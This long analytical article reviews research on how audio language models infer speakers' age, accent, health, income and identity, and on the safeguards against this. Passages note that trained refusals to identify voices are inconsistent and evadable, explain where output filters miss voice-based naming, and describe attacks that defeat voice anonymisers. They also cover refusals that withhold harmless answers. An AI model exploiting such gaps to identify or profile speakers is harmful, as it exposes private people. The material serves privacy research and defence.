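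HearSay also marks answers loosely. Its examples of successful inferences include "50-60 years old" for both a speaker labelled a senior adult and one labelled elderly. "Teenager" counts as a correct answer for a speaker labelled a "young adult". The age scores therefore can't be used to work out how many years off the models usually are.

In *AudioPrivacy*, the best general model on age was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a gain of 21.3% on speech. Its gain fell to 3.6% on singing and to zero on coughs, laughs and footsteps. The sung clips are nearly as long as the spoken ones, so length doesn't explain the drop on singing. Either singing obscures the relevant cues, or the model relied partly on what people said. The speakers chose their own topics, and talking about grandchildren or exams hints at a person's age even in a transcript.

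Another model, MiMo-Audio, gained between 5.3% and 6.1% on every type of sound, including footsteps on stairs. A model that can infer age from a voice should do better on speech than on footsteps. MiMo-Audio probably gave about the same plausible age each time, which is more accurate than guessing the middle of the age range if most of the volunteers are younger than that.

Gifts scored 92.3 out of 100 on age, but the scoring used seven age bands and gave partial credit for near misses, so this is not the share of correct answers. If an answer loses a sixth of the mark for each band of error, and the bands are equally common, always answering "forties" would score 71. Language models that received only a transcript and a written description of the sounds scored between 75.3 and 80.5. An audio model had written those descriptions, so they may have mentioned an old or young voice. Even so,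 the scoring makes the voice's contribution look larger than it is.

### Accent and region

An accent label describes how someone pronounces a language, not their birthplace or nationality. Feng and colleagues point out that nationality can't be inferred reliably from speech, especially for people who are multilingual or belong to a diaspora. If a woman grew up in Glasgow with Polish parents, a model could reasonably label her accent Scottish but be wrong if it inferred her nationality from that label.

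The accent categories in *HearSay* are broad, such as Slavic, Arabic, Romance, Germanic, South Asian and East Asian. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct one 54.1% of the time, well above the 14% expected from guessing among seven groups. The models' explanations refer to how speakers pronounced "Stella", "slabs" and "Wednesday", which suggests that the speakers were reading a set passage, so their word choice probably didn't help much.

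HearSay also tested the models on transcripts without the audio, to check whether they were relying on words. Accuracy fell below chance. This supports the paper's conclusion that the audio matters, but less strongly than the low score implies. A model with no useful information could still guess, so a score below chance suggests that many of the text-only responses didn't commit to an answer. The control also can't rule out that the models used cues from the microphone or the room.

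The four models in *The Man Behind the Sound* identified speakers' accents correctly 31–40% of the time when asked plainly, compared with 4.9% for random guessing among 23 possible accents. Their accuracy varied by accent. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly answered American, Canadian, Indian, British, Irish or Australian, and did very badly on speakers with any other accent. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy for a particular speaker.

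The researchers also compared Gifts with 50 human volunteers, who listened to clips from three of the invented profiles. On accent, Gifts scored 66.7 and the volunteers scored 30.7. But none of the volunteers described themselves as native English speakers, and three profiles are too few to establish that machines recognise accents better than people.

*AudioPrivacy* labels origin as one of seven regions of China. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.4% on speech and the other two models scored 0%, all below the 11% expected from random guessing. After fine-tuning on the dataset, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 41.3%, which at first sight suggests that it had learned regional accents.

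The study's figures for region can't be read as a measure of what a voice reveals, because the models also inferred region from footsteps and clapping. The fine-tuned model gained 34.5% on region from those sounds alone. A conventional classifier gained 32.7% from them, more than the 27.8% it gained from speech. Footsteps and clapping carry no accent, and the test speakers weren't in the training data, so the models can't have recognised individuals. The models may have picked up on differences in phones, rooms or floors between regions, but the study doesn't test these explanations.

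### Sounding ill and having a diagnosis

Health labels vary more than any others in what they measure. *HearSay* labels each person only as healthy or ill, and its recordings are 1,452 coughs, laughs, sighs and similar sounds. No model scored above 50%, which is chance level if the two groups are equally common. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly inferred illness from a deep, low-pitched sigh on the grounds that such sighs often accompany fatigue, but healthy people also sigh when they are tired.

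*The Man Behind the Sound* tested whether models could identify which of six conditions a patient had: Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech), anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Qwen2-Audio answered correctly 48.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random guessing.

This may not be diagnosis, because the recordings come from three separate collections. One contains speech from people with dysarthria, and another contains interviews about psychological distress. A model could narrow down the condition from the type of recording or from what the person was talking about. The test also included only patients, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell a sick person from a healthy one.

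In *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection*, Giri, Pang and Kawahara (2026) asked four models, including Qwen2-Audio, whether the speakers in audio recordings had Parkinson's disease. The recordings were of patients and healthy people speaking Czech, German or Spanish. The speakers held a vowel, read aloud or repeated syllables quickly, so their words revealed little about their health. Each model's score was the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people it classified correctly, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

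The models scored between 46% and 56%. When the researchers added written descriptions of the acoustic measurements doctors associate with Parkinson's, such as jitter and shimmer, the scores stayed between 47% and 58%. A model that chose correctly among six conditions about half the time was therefore close to useless at detecting one of them when the test included healthy people and controlled the spoken content.

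The models still encoded the information. On the three languages combined, a probe scored 85.1% on the best layer of Qwen2-Audio's encoder and 79.3% on the best layer of its language model, while the model's own answers scored 55.0%. As with speaking style in *Heard but Not Heeded*, much of what a probe could detect reached the language model without affecting its answers.

Giri and colleagues chose the best layer using the test recordings, which somewhat inflates the probe results. They also report results with the layer chosen beforehand, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. For the combined languages, the encoder's AUC barely changed, from 0.911 to 0.903. But it fell from 0.828 to 0.702 when the probe was trained only on German and Czech and tested on Spanish. An engineer screening callers in a new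 language wouldn't know the best layer in advance, so 0.702 is the more realistic figure.

Shahin and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio detects dementia and milder cognitive decline about as well as classifiers trained for the task. One of their two datasets has 507 recordings of people aged 61 to 87 describing a picture in English or Mandarin. People with mild cognitive impairment made 285 of these recordings, so always answering "impaired" would be right 56% of the time. In the other dataset, people also listed animals and words beginning with P.

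These exercises are designed to expose memory and language problems, so the words themselves contain much of the evidence. Some prompts stated that an elderly person was taking a cognitive test, and some gave the person's age and sex. Others included instructions to transcribe the speech before judging. More detailed prompts improved accuracy. The result supports using such a model in a memory clinic, but it is little evidence of whether the model could detect these problems in a caller who only wants to cancel an appointment.

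Depression is harder to detect from speech than aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. In *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark of probes on clinical speech, the best AUC was 0.65 for depression and 0.97 for aphasia when training and test recordings came from the same dataset.

The benchmark also tests whether a probe trained on one condition can detect another. A probe trained on recordings of people with dementia reached an AUC of 0.94 for aphasia. Probes trained to recognise emotions reached 0.74–0.75 for depression, higher than any probe trained on the depression recordings themselves. Because the training and test recordings come from different datasets, quirks of one dataset are unlikely to explain these scores. The scores suggest that the probes detect disordered or sad-sounding speech more than a specific disease. A person might reasonably want to keep these traits private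 too, even though they don't amount to a diagnosis.

### Step-by-step reasoning and the income result

In *HearSay*, asking Qwen3-Omni-Flash to describe the voice and reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy on accent by 22.1 percentage points. The paper calls this a 4.5-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 6% to 28%. The model also scored 28% in the main results, so those results seem to include the reasoning step. Because 6% is well below chance, the reasoning may have helped partly by getting the model to commit to one of the categories.

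Other models got worse with reasoning. Kimi-Audio lost 13.7 points on income, and Qwen2.5-Omni lost 23.5 on weight. *The Man Behind the Sound* had found similar losses in older models. When asked to include its reasoning, Qwen2-Audio fell from 39.6% to 26.7% on accent and from 48.8% to 33.5% on health. In one case it correctly identified a Scottish accent when asked directly, but called the same speaker American when asked to explain. *HearSay* concludes that privacy risk grows as models reason better, but its evidence comes mainly from one model, so this is more a reasonable prediction than an established trend.

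Qwen3-Omni-Flash also stood out on income, scoring 61.19%, with reasoning contributing 10.8 points. Guessing would score 33% if the three income levels were equally common. But MERaLiON scored 51.7%, and the researchers found that its answers hardly changed when they gave it empty audio. If MERaLiON wasn't using the voice, about half the speakers must have had the income level it usually gave. The baseline for Qwen3-Omni-Flash's score may therefore be about 50% rather than 33%, although the paper describes its categories as well balanced.

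The models' explanations also read like stereotypes. One model infers a low income from a rough, strained voice and a high income from polished, confident diction. In a collection of lecture videos, this association could be accurate often enough to raise the model's score. A model that applied it to the clinic's patients could wrongly infer that someone with a sore throat has a low income.

### Refusals

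Most of the open models in *HearSay* answered almost every question about gender, age and accent. Refusals were more common for income, averaging 20%, but the rate varied widely between models. MiniCPM-o refused 95.5% of the income questions, while Qwen2-Audio and MERaLiON refused none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, refused 46.3% of income questions but only 0.6% of accent questions.

GPT-4o-Audio refused most often, including every question about weight. On gender, it refused 63.4% of the time and was right 4.3% of the time, so it was right on about 12% of the clips it didn't refuse, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This suggests that the refusal rate is an underestimate, because the automatic judge was probably marking some evasive responses as wrong answers.

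HearSay also tested a short privacy note in the prompt, asking the model to avoid speculating about sensitive attributes. Across six models, refusals rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income, from 15% to 44% for health and from 1% to 32% for age. They reached only 14% for accent and stayed below 1% for gender. A company could add such a note to its own product at no cost, but it wouldn't constrain someone who runs an open model and writes the prompt.

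### Abilities that developers trained

According to Shahin and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio was trained on about 30 audio tasks, including age prediction, emotion recognition and speaker recognition. Its developers therefore taught it to estimate a speaker's age. *HearSay* describes the leakage of private attributes as an emergent property of pre-training, meaning that models acquired it without anyone aiming for it, but that is wrong for some of these abilities.

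Developers have a reason to train audio models to recognize speaker traits, because AudioBench, a standard test for these models, includes accent, gender and emotion recognition. HearSay does not compare its eight attributes with each model's training tasks, so it does not show that any of these abilities emerged without being taught.

Developers commonly train models to infer some traits, but an ability to infer health would more likely be unintended. Giri and colleagues suggest that the four models failed to detect Parkinson's disease because their developers had trained them for general audio understanding instead of subtle signs of disease. So far, the models' direct answers have been most accurate on the commonly trained traits and least accurate on health.

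Training a model on age and emotion may also make its encoder more informative about disease. Qwen2-Audio's developers updated its Whisper-derived encoder while training on the 30 tasks. In the Parkinson's study, a probe on that encoder had an AUC of 0.911 on the three languages combined, compared with 0.789 for Whisper. The Qwen2-Audio probe also did better on Spanish when trained on the other two languages (0.828 against 0.709), though the two were almost equal on Czech. The results fit such an effect, but the study wasn't designed to compare the encoders before and after Qwen2-Audio's training, so other differences could be responsible.

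### Comparison with purpose-built profilers

Researchers have long trained classifiers to predict specific traits from speech, and their results show how much more a system might infer from a voice when it is designed to do so. The best classifiers in *Vox-Profile* correctly identified sex 98.0% of the time, age group 69.5% of the time (from three options), and English accent 75.8% of the time (from 16 options). With only three broad accent regions, accuracy was about 93%.

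Classifiers built on Whisper, a model trained to transcribe speech, gave the best results for all of these except the three broad regions. A classifier built on ECAPA-TDNN scored only 59.3% on age and 42.3% on the 16 accents, even though that network was designed to recognise speakers.

General audio models identify sex as well as these classifiers do but seem worse at identifying accent, where the best HearSay score was 54% with fewer categories to choose from. The datasets differ, so this gap is only a rough indication. *AudioPrivacy* allows a closer comparison because all its systems processed recordings of the same people. The table shows the gains from speech.

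| Trait | Best general model without fine-tuning | Best purpose-built classifier | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86.2% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Age | 21.3% | 32.0% | 37.8% |
| Region | 4.4% | 29.4% | 41.3% |

Without fine-tuning, the general models performed worse than the purpose-built classifiers on all three traits. After fine-tuning, the smallest general model outperformed the classifiers, which needed a separate model for each combination of trait and sound. The comparison somewhat favours the general model, because the classifiers received at most three seconds of each recording and the researchers mention no such limit for the general model.

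Fine-tuning took three passes through recordings of 800 people and trained small added modules instead of the full model. Before fine-tuning, the model had gained nothing on age or region. The answers an open model gives today are therefore a poor guide to what it could infer after someone downloads and fine-tunes it.

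## Speaker recognition by conversational models and the limits placed on it

An audio language model can recognise a speaker in three ways. It can tell voices apart within a conversation, for example by detecting that a patient's daughter has taken over the phone. It can match a voice to an earlier sample, which would link an anonymous message to one from last month. It can also name someone from the voice alone, without an earlier sample, but only if its training paired that voice with a name. Recognising a caller takes more detail than estimating her age, which thousands of people share.

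Developers sell the ability to tell voices apart as a feature. Android Authority reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe attributes recorded speech to up to three speakers, with experimental support for more. A label such as "speaker 2" does not identify anyone outside the recording. Matching voices and naming speakers can expose a person, but general models are much worse at these tasks than at recognising a speaker's sex.

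### Matching a voice to an earlier sample

In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six audio language models pairs of clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews on YouTube. They asked each model whether both clips came from the same person and how confident it was, from 0 to 100, then computed the equal error rate (EER) from the confidence scores. The table leaves out one model because 76% of its responses contained no usable score.

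| Model | EER, standard list | EER, hard list (same-sex pairs only) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 22.6% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, a dedicated speaker recogniser | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Much of this performance could come from recognising sex. About half of all random pairs of different VoxCeleb1 speakers share a sex, so a model that recognised sex perfectly but used no other information would have an EER of about 34% on random pairs. Of the general models in the table, only GPT-4o had a lower EER. On the hard list, where sex doesn't help, GPT-4o did much worse but still better than chance.

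Gemini 3 Flash had an EER of 45.1% on the standard list even though it stated the speaker's sex correctly 92% of the time. Its confidence scores therefore poorly reflected the information it had already reported. All the models' scores were also coarse, with no more than 16 different values each.

Accuracy also depends on how the model receives the two clips it is comparing. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (2025), Kimi-Audio's accuracy on one VoxCeleb test was 64% when the researchers supplied the clips separately, 70% when they joined them with a silence in between, and 50%, which is chance, when they mixed them together.

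Fine-tuning makes a much bigger difference, as it did for age and region. *TS-SP* (2026) tested three untuned models, the best of which had an EER of 32.0% on the standard VoxCeleb1 list. The simpler of its two training methods lowered this to 7.0%. The more elaborate method did better still on VoxCeleb, but the extra gain disappeared on CN-Celeb, another collection of recordings. In *CoLMbo-SV* (2026), fine-tuned Kimi-Audio had an EER of 4.8%, and 6.0% on recordings from a collection that wasn't in its training data. Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned on the same data, still had an EER of 35.1%.

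Thebaud and colleagues instead connected a dedicated speaker recogniser to a small text model, TinyLLaMA. After training, the combination had an EER of 1.9%. The newest commercial model in these studies is Gemini 3 Flash, so the studies don't show how well the voice models OpenAI and Google have released since can match voices.

### Naming public figures

The main experiment on naming people is in *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*. The researchers chose 12 public figures, including politicians, entertainers, scientists and a poet, and collected 150 clips of each. The clips came from YouTube videos that premiered after the summer of 2024, later than GPT-4o's training data, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

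For each model, the researchers removed the clips whose speaker it could name from the transcript alone. They then asked the model who was speaking in each remaining clip and took the majority of five answers. Accuracy for GPT-4o includes only the clips for which it didn't refuse to answer. The last row of the table is the plain average over all 12 people.

| Speaker | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, refused | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct | Qwen2-Audio, correct |
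|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 100.0% | 16.1% | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Kamala Harris | 72.1% | 6.9% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| Grant Sanderson | 70.1% | 7.4% | 54.4% | 0.0% |
| Barack Obama | 64.4% | 2.2% | 35.3% | 23.1% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | 31.8% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Ocean Vuong | 11.5% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 51% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

A random guess among all the world's famous people is almost never right, so 51% is far above chance, and recognising sex can't explain it. The filter doesn't fully isolate the voice, because it removes only clips where the words alone were enough to identify the speaker. A model may still identify someone from the words and voice together. For example, a transcript about mathematics may not be enough to identify Grant Sanderson, who makes videos on the subject, but the same words in a young American man's voice might be.

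Qwen2-Audio's low accuracy wasn't due to caution. Between 51% and 84% of its responses, depending on the speaker, contained no name, and some were irrelevant, such as "This is a rhombus".

He and colleagues write that the ability extends to private individuals, but they didn't test any. Their own explanation gives reason to doubt this, since they think GPT-4o learned to connect voices with names from media in which the two occur together, and few of a clinic's patients appear in such media. Fame alone doesn't predict the results, because both GPT-4o and Gemini named Sanderson much more often than Jimmy Donaldson, a YouTuber with a far larger audience. Matching is the more realistic danger for the patient who leaves a message without her name, as it needs only one earlier recording of her.

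All three models in this experiment have since been replaced, and the results may be too low or too high for their successors. A newer model may have learned more voices, but its developer may also have trained it to refuse more consistently.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an early account of a limit on speaker recognition. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify someone by voice, with exceptions for recordings whose words identify the speaker and for famous quotations. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to name a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence.

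In OpenAI's tests, an early version of GPT-4o refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. The share of permitted requests answered correctly rose from 70% to 83%.

OpenAI handled questions about a speaker's traits differently from requests to identify the speaker. It trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, but to hedge its answers to questions about accent. Across both kinds of question, the released model behaved as intended 84% of the time.

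Newer documents give less detail about these limits. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live-1 as the default voice model for ChatGPT's paying users, with a smaller version for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), internal and external testers tried to provoke unsafe behaviour in several areas, including speaker identification. OpenAI says later rounds of testing confirmed its mitigations for the problems found. But the card's tables cover subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and personal data, and give no refusal rate for speaker identification.

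One of the GPT-Live evaluations may not test how the model responds to a speaker's voice. OpenAI used real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and writes that it transcribed the audio and then generated the model's response. If the model received only the transcript, it could not have recognised anyone by voice.

Google's model cards report no results on speaker identification either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of harmful content that its safety policies aim to prevent, including hate speech and dangerous medical advice, but not speaker identification. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers the model that labels speakers, but reports no test of whether the model can name or match them. Both cards refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying model, for further risks and mitigations.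 Of these four documents, only the one from 2024 states how often a model refuses to identify a speaker.

### What each safeguard removes

#### Trained refusals

Developers reward the model for refusing certain requests, but it may still compute everything it would need to comply. OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 98%, while He and colleagues, using different recordings and prompts, found that GPT-4o refused only about 6% of the time. People can therefore evade this safeguard.

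Refusals were also inconsistent when no one was trying to evade them. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), GPT-4o tended to refuse one set of speaker verification questions and answer another that was essentially the same. In the later tests by Thebaud and colleagues, GPT-4o audio gave a usable answer for all but 0.05% of the pairs. OpenAI's rule concerns identifying someone from a voice, and it isn't clear whether it covers comparing two clips.

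Models don't always apply the caution they learned from text to audio. He et al. simulated a law office in which the instructions ruled out inferring emotion. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused every time when they received only transcripts. When they received the recordings, GPT-4o refused 43% of the time and Gemini never refused.

A model can refuse to answer questions about a speaker, but the speaker's voice may still affect its other answers. He and colleagues asked for promotion decisions about employees who all spoke the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", in 43 synthetic voices. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 employees with male voices and 8 of the 23 with female voices. With so few voices, chance could explain much of the gap, and some variants of the test showed little or no bias. In a cascade, though, the language model would have received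 the same text each time, so the voice couldn't have affected its decision.

When models refuse to identify speakers, users lose some harmless answers. For example, someone who asks which president gave a recorded speech may get no answer.

#### Output filters

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. In GPT-Live, OpenAI's checks run during the conversation and can steer the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. A filter has an advantage over a trained refusal, because a request that gets past the model still has to get past the filter.

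Filters work best when the output alone shows that something is wrong. OpenAI built one to stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices. It compares the generated voice with the approved one and blocks the output if they differ, so it is itself a speaker recogniser. In OpenAI's tests it caught every meaningful deviation, but about 4% of the English outputs it flagged were false alarms, each of which could end a conversation unnecessarily.

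Naming a speaker from their voice is harder to detect. If a clinic's phone system says "Thank you, Mrs Murray", a filter that checks only this sentence can't determine whether the caller gave her name or the model recognised her voice. A better filter would also check whether the name appears in the transcript or the patient's file. Even this filter would detect only names, so it would miss a decision that the caller's voice influenced if the model didn't mention the voice.

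#### Passing only a transcript

When a cascaded system passes only the speaker's words to the language model, the model can't recognise her voice, however cleverly a user phrases a request. This protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The stored recording and her choice of words can still reveal who she is.

The user loses everything the words don't convey. A language tutor can't detect a mispronounced vowel, and an assistant can't detect laughter or a second person starting to talk. Responses are also slower. He et al. describe lower delay as the main motive for end-to-end models, and GPT-4o responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average. When the words are enough, as they were for sorting news items in Billa's experiment, the loss may be slight.

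#### Least privilege

He and colleagues want developers to choose between these designs by the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule used since the 1970s that each part of a system should get only the access it needs for its job. A PDF reader doesn't need the microphone, and a bank teller who can see a customer's balance usually can't alter past transactions. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only carries out spoken commands should receive a transcript, and its developer should have to justify giving it the audio.

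Some tasks need only part of the information in the audio. A pronunciation tutor, for example, needs vowels and intonation but not the speaker's identity. He and colleagues suggest training on anonymised voices, or removing features such as pitch and formants from the input before the language model receives it. They present this as an open research problem. It is hard because the tutor needs the formants to tell vowels apart.

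The principle is also harder to apply to a general assistant than to a clinic's message line, because the assistant's developer doesn't know whether the next request will be for a taxi or for help with a French accent. One option is to send transcripts by default and ask the user before sending audio for a task that requires it. This would add a step for the user, and someone would have to decide which tasks qualify.

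### An assistant that has to know its users

Some assistants have a good reason to recognise voices. Suppose a patient tells her smart speaker about an appointment on Thursday and asks it not to tell anyone else. Later, her son asks it what she is doing on Thursday. If the assistant can't tell their voices apart, it must either reveal the appointment to him or withhold it from her as well.

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, calls this problem interactional privacy and introduces a benchmark for it. The benchmark contains 7,107 test items, half in English and half in Chinese, with nearly 33 hours of synthetic speech. In a typical item, one speaker reveals a secret and asks for confidentiality, and then either the same speaker or another one asks about it. A language model judges whether the response discloses the secret.

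The items come in three tiers. In Tier 1, the speaker forbids sharing a secret with anyone, so the model should always withhold it. In Tier 2, the speaker asks to keep the secret "between us", and the model should reveal it only to that speaker. The same rule applies in Tier 3, but the speaker doesn't ask for secrecy, so the model must infer that, say, a worry about medical results is private. In Tiers 2 and 3, a model that ignores the voice will score about 50%.

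| Model (English items) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text with correct speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 26.9% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

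Among the open models, the benchmark's precision and recall figures imply that Kimi-Audio withheld Tier 2 secrets about 73% of the time whether the speaker was the owner or the wrong person, so the voice made no difference. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, also open models, revealed most secrets even in Tier 1, which doesn't require recognising anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro did use the voice, but it still revealed about 23% of the Tier 2 secrets to the wrong person and refused the owner about as often.

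Wang and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that the main barrier is common sense and knowledge of the world rather than voice processing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.2% on Tier 3 when it worked from text with speaker labels (the top row of the table), but 55.5% when it worked from the sound. Its common sense was presumably the same in both cases, so most of the loss must come from having to work from the voice.

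In a control test, one speaker stated a harmless fact and another asked about it. The models answered correctly 90–99% of the time in English, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models can follow a conversation between several people. But the right answer was the same whoever asked, so a model could pass without noticing that the speaker had changed.

Another test hints that a change of voice does affect some conversational models. Half of the two-turn dialogues in the test had a change of speaker, and these accounted for 59–61% of the errors made by three open models. If the voice had made no difference, the share would have been about 50%, as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

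The results were similar on real voices. Eighteen volunteers recorded 586 of the utterances, and the open models again scored close to 50% on Tiers 2 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.9% on Tier 2 in English, almost the same as on synthetic speech.

*VoxSafeBench*, a follow-up by the same group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested how models respond when only the sound signals a risk, such as a child's voice asking how to change a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, and responded well when it appeared in writing. They often failed to act on it when it was only audible, even though the instructions included a reminder that the voice might matter. A model that can report something about a speaker may therefore still fail to use it when answering a request.

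Training can narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on more than 4,000 hours of such dialogues, mixed with ordinary speech tasks to preserve its other skills. The model's Tier 2 score in English rose from 49.6% to 83.9%, and it scored 87.7% on the volunteers' recordings. When the second speaker's voice was similar to the owner's, accuracy on the synthetic items fell to 77.5%.

This training improves privacy within the household by making the model respond according to who is speaking. It needn't conflict with OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o, since the assistant only has to tell whether two voices belong to the same person, without naming anyone. But the same ability might also help a stranger link two recordings of one person.

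The text-only result suggests a design in which a separate speaker recogniser compares the voices and gives the language model only a transcript marked "speaker A" and "speaker B". Wang and colleagues reject voice checks outside the model because these either require every user to register in advance or keep each person's history separate, which makes the assistant less useful to a family. A recogniser that assigned a new label to each unfamiliar voice would avoid registration, but it would still have to store a voice sample or embedding for everyone it hears, including visitors who never agreed to it. It would also make mistakes, which the 88.4% figure doesn't reflect because it was measured on perfectly labelled text.

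## How voice anonymisation works and what it achieved in 2024

An anonymiser alters a recording before a model receives it, whereas refusals and filters limit what the model then reports about the voice. It gives the speaker a substitute voice, called a pseudo-speaker, while trying to keep the words and sometimes the emotion. Suppose the clinic wants an outside company to transcribe its phone messages and flag callers who sound distressed. If the clinic anonymises the messages first, the company should be able to do both without being able to match a message to a person.

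The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge tested voice anonymisers. With the strongest one, a speaker recogniser performed no better than chance, but the anonymiser also removed almost all the emotion from the voice.

### The game between user and attacker

Tomashenko and colleagues, who organised the challenge, describe it as a game between a user and an attacker. The user anonymises recordings, such as the patient's message, and shares them as trial utterances. The attacker has enrolment utterances from known people, such as an old voicemail from Mrs Murray, and tries to match them to the trial utterances.

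*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) required an anonymiser to output sound, hide the speaker's identity, and leave the words and emotion undistorted. The anonymiser also had to choose the pseudo-speaker for each recording independently, without using labels that show who is speaking. It could draw a new voice every time or give everyone the same one.

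An anonymiser's measured strength depends heavily on how much the attacker knows and does. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, compare three attackers:

| Attacker | Enrolment utterances | Speaker recogniser's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised | Original speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised speech |

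The ignorant attacker doesn't realise the user has changed the voices. The lazy-informed attacker has a copy of the anonymiser and runs the enrolment utterances through it, so both sides of the comparison have the same distortions. The semi-informed attacker also retrains the speaker recogniser on anonymised speech, so it learns which differences between speakers remain after anonymisation.

None of these attackers knows which pseudo-speaker the anonymiser drew for each recording. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) also tested an informed attacker, who does know. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, an attacker whose enrolment utterances have the same pseudo-speakers as the trial utterances can identify people as well as if the speech had not been anonymised.

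K2, a system from the 2020 challenge, shows how misleading it can be to test against a weak attacker. Its equal error rate (EER) was above 50% against the ignorant attacker, which looks like perfect protection, but only 3.75% against the lazy-informed attacker, close to the 3.29% for unprotected speech. K2's output sounded so unlike the original recordings that comparing the two was useless, but the speakers in the output still differed from one another. On the six systems that the organisers tested with a retrained recogniser, the semi-informed attacker did better than the other two. *Vocoder drift in x-vector-based speaker anonymization* (2023) reports the same benefit from retraining.

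The 2024 challenge used only the semi-informed attacker, which its organisers considered the strongest known. For each anonymiser, the attacker runs 104,014 audiobook recordings of 921 people through it and trains an ECAPA-TDNN speaker recogniser on the output. The attacker then anonymises 438 enrolment utterances from 29 other people and averages each person's speaker embeddings. The attacker uses cosine similarity to compare these averages with the embeddings of the trial utterances. The test contained 997 pairs from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. The organisers calculated the EER separately for women and men and averaged the two, so recognising a speaker's sex didn't help the attacker.

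### Voice conversion

The simplest anonymiser in the 2024 challenge, a baseline called B2, needs no training data. It moves the peaks in the sound's spectrum, which roughly correspond to the formants. It writes each peak's frequency as an angle φ and replaces φ with φ^α, where α is a random number between 0.5 and 0.9. With α at 0.8, a peak at 500 Hz rises to about 690 Hz, and one at 3,500 Hz falls to about 3,280 Hz. B2 doesn't change the pitch. Its EER was 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for unprotected speech, so it gave no measurable protection against an attacker who had trained on its output.

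Most of the submitted systems used neural voice conversion, which separates a recording into parts, replaces the part that identifies the speaker, and builds new speech from the result. The baseline B1 does this in three steps:

1. It extracts the pitch, a speaker embedding of 512 numbers, and a series of vectors from inside a transcription model that represent the words.
2. It finds the 200 embeddings in an outside collection that are furthest from the speaker's own, picks 100 of them at random and averages them to make a pseudo-speaker.
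3. It synthesises speech from the new embedding, the original pitch and the original word vectors.

B1's EER was only 6.1%. Replacing the speaker embedding protects the speaker only if the other parts don't also identify them. B1's word vectors do, because training on transcripts removes only some of the information about the speaker's identity. *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?* (Champion, Jouvet and Larcher, 2022) cites an earlier test in which a classifier used these vectors to identify speakers among 921 people with 96.8% accuracy.

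Some voice converters have no separate speaker embedding. T8-2, the second system from team 8, converts speech into WavLM features, one vector for each short moment. For each vector, it finds the four most similar vectors in recordings of another person, averages them, and turns the averages back into sound. The output sounds very much like the other person but keeps the original speaker's rhythm and intonation. T8-2's EER was 6.9%.

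### Why the word vectors need a further bottleneck

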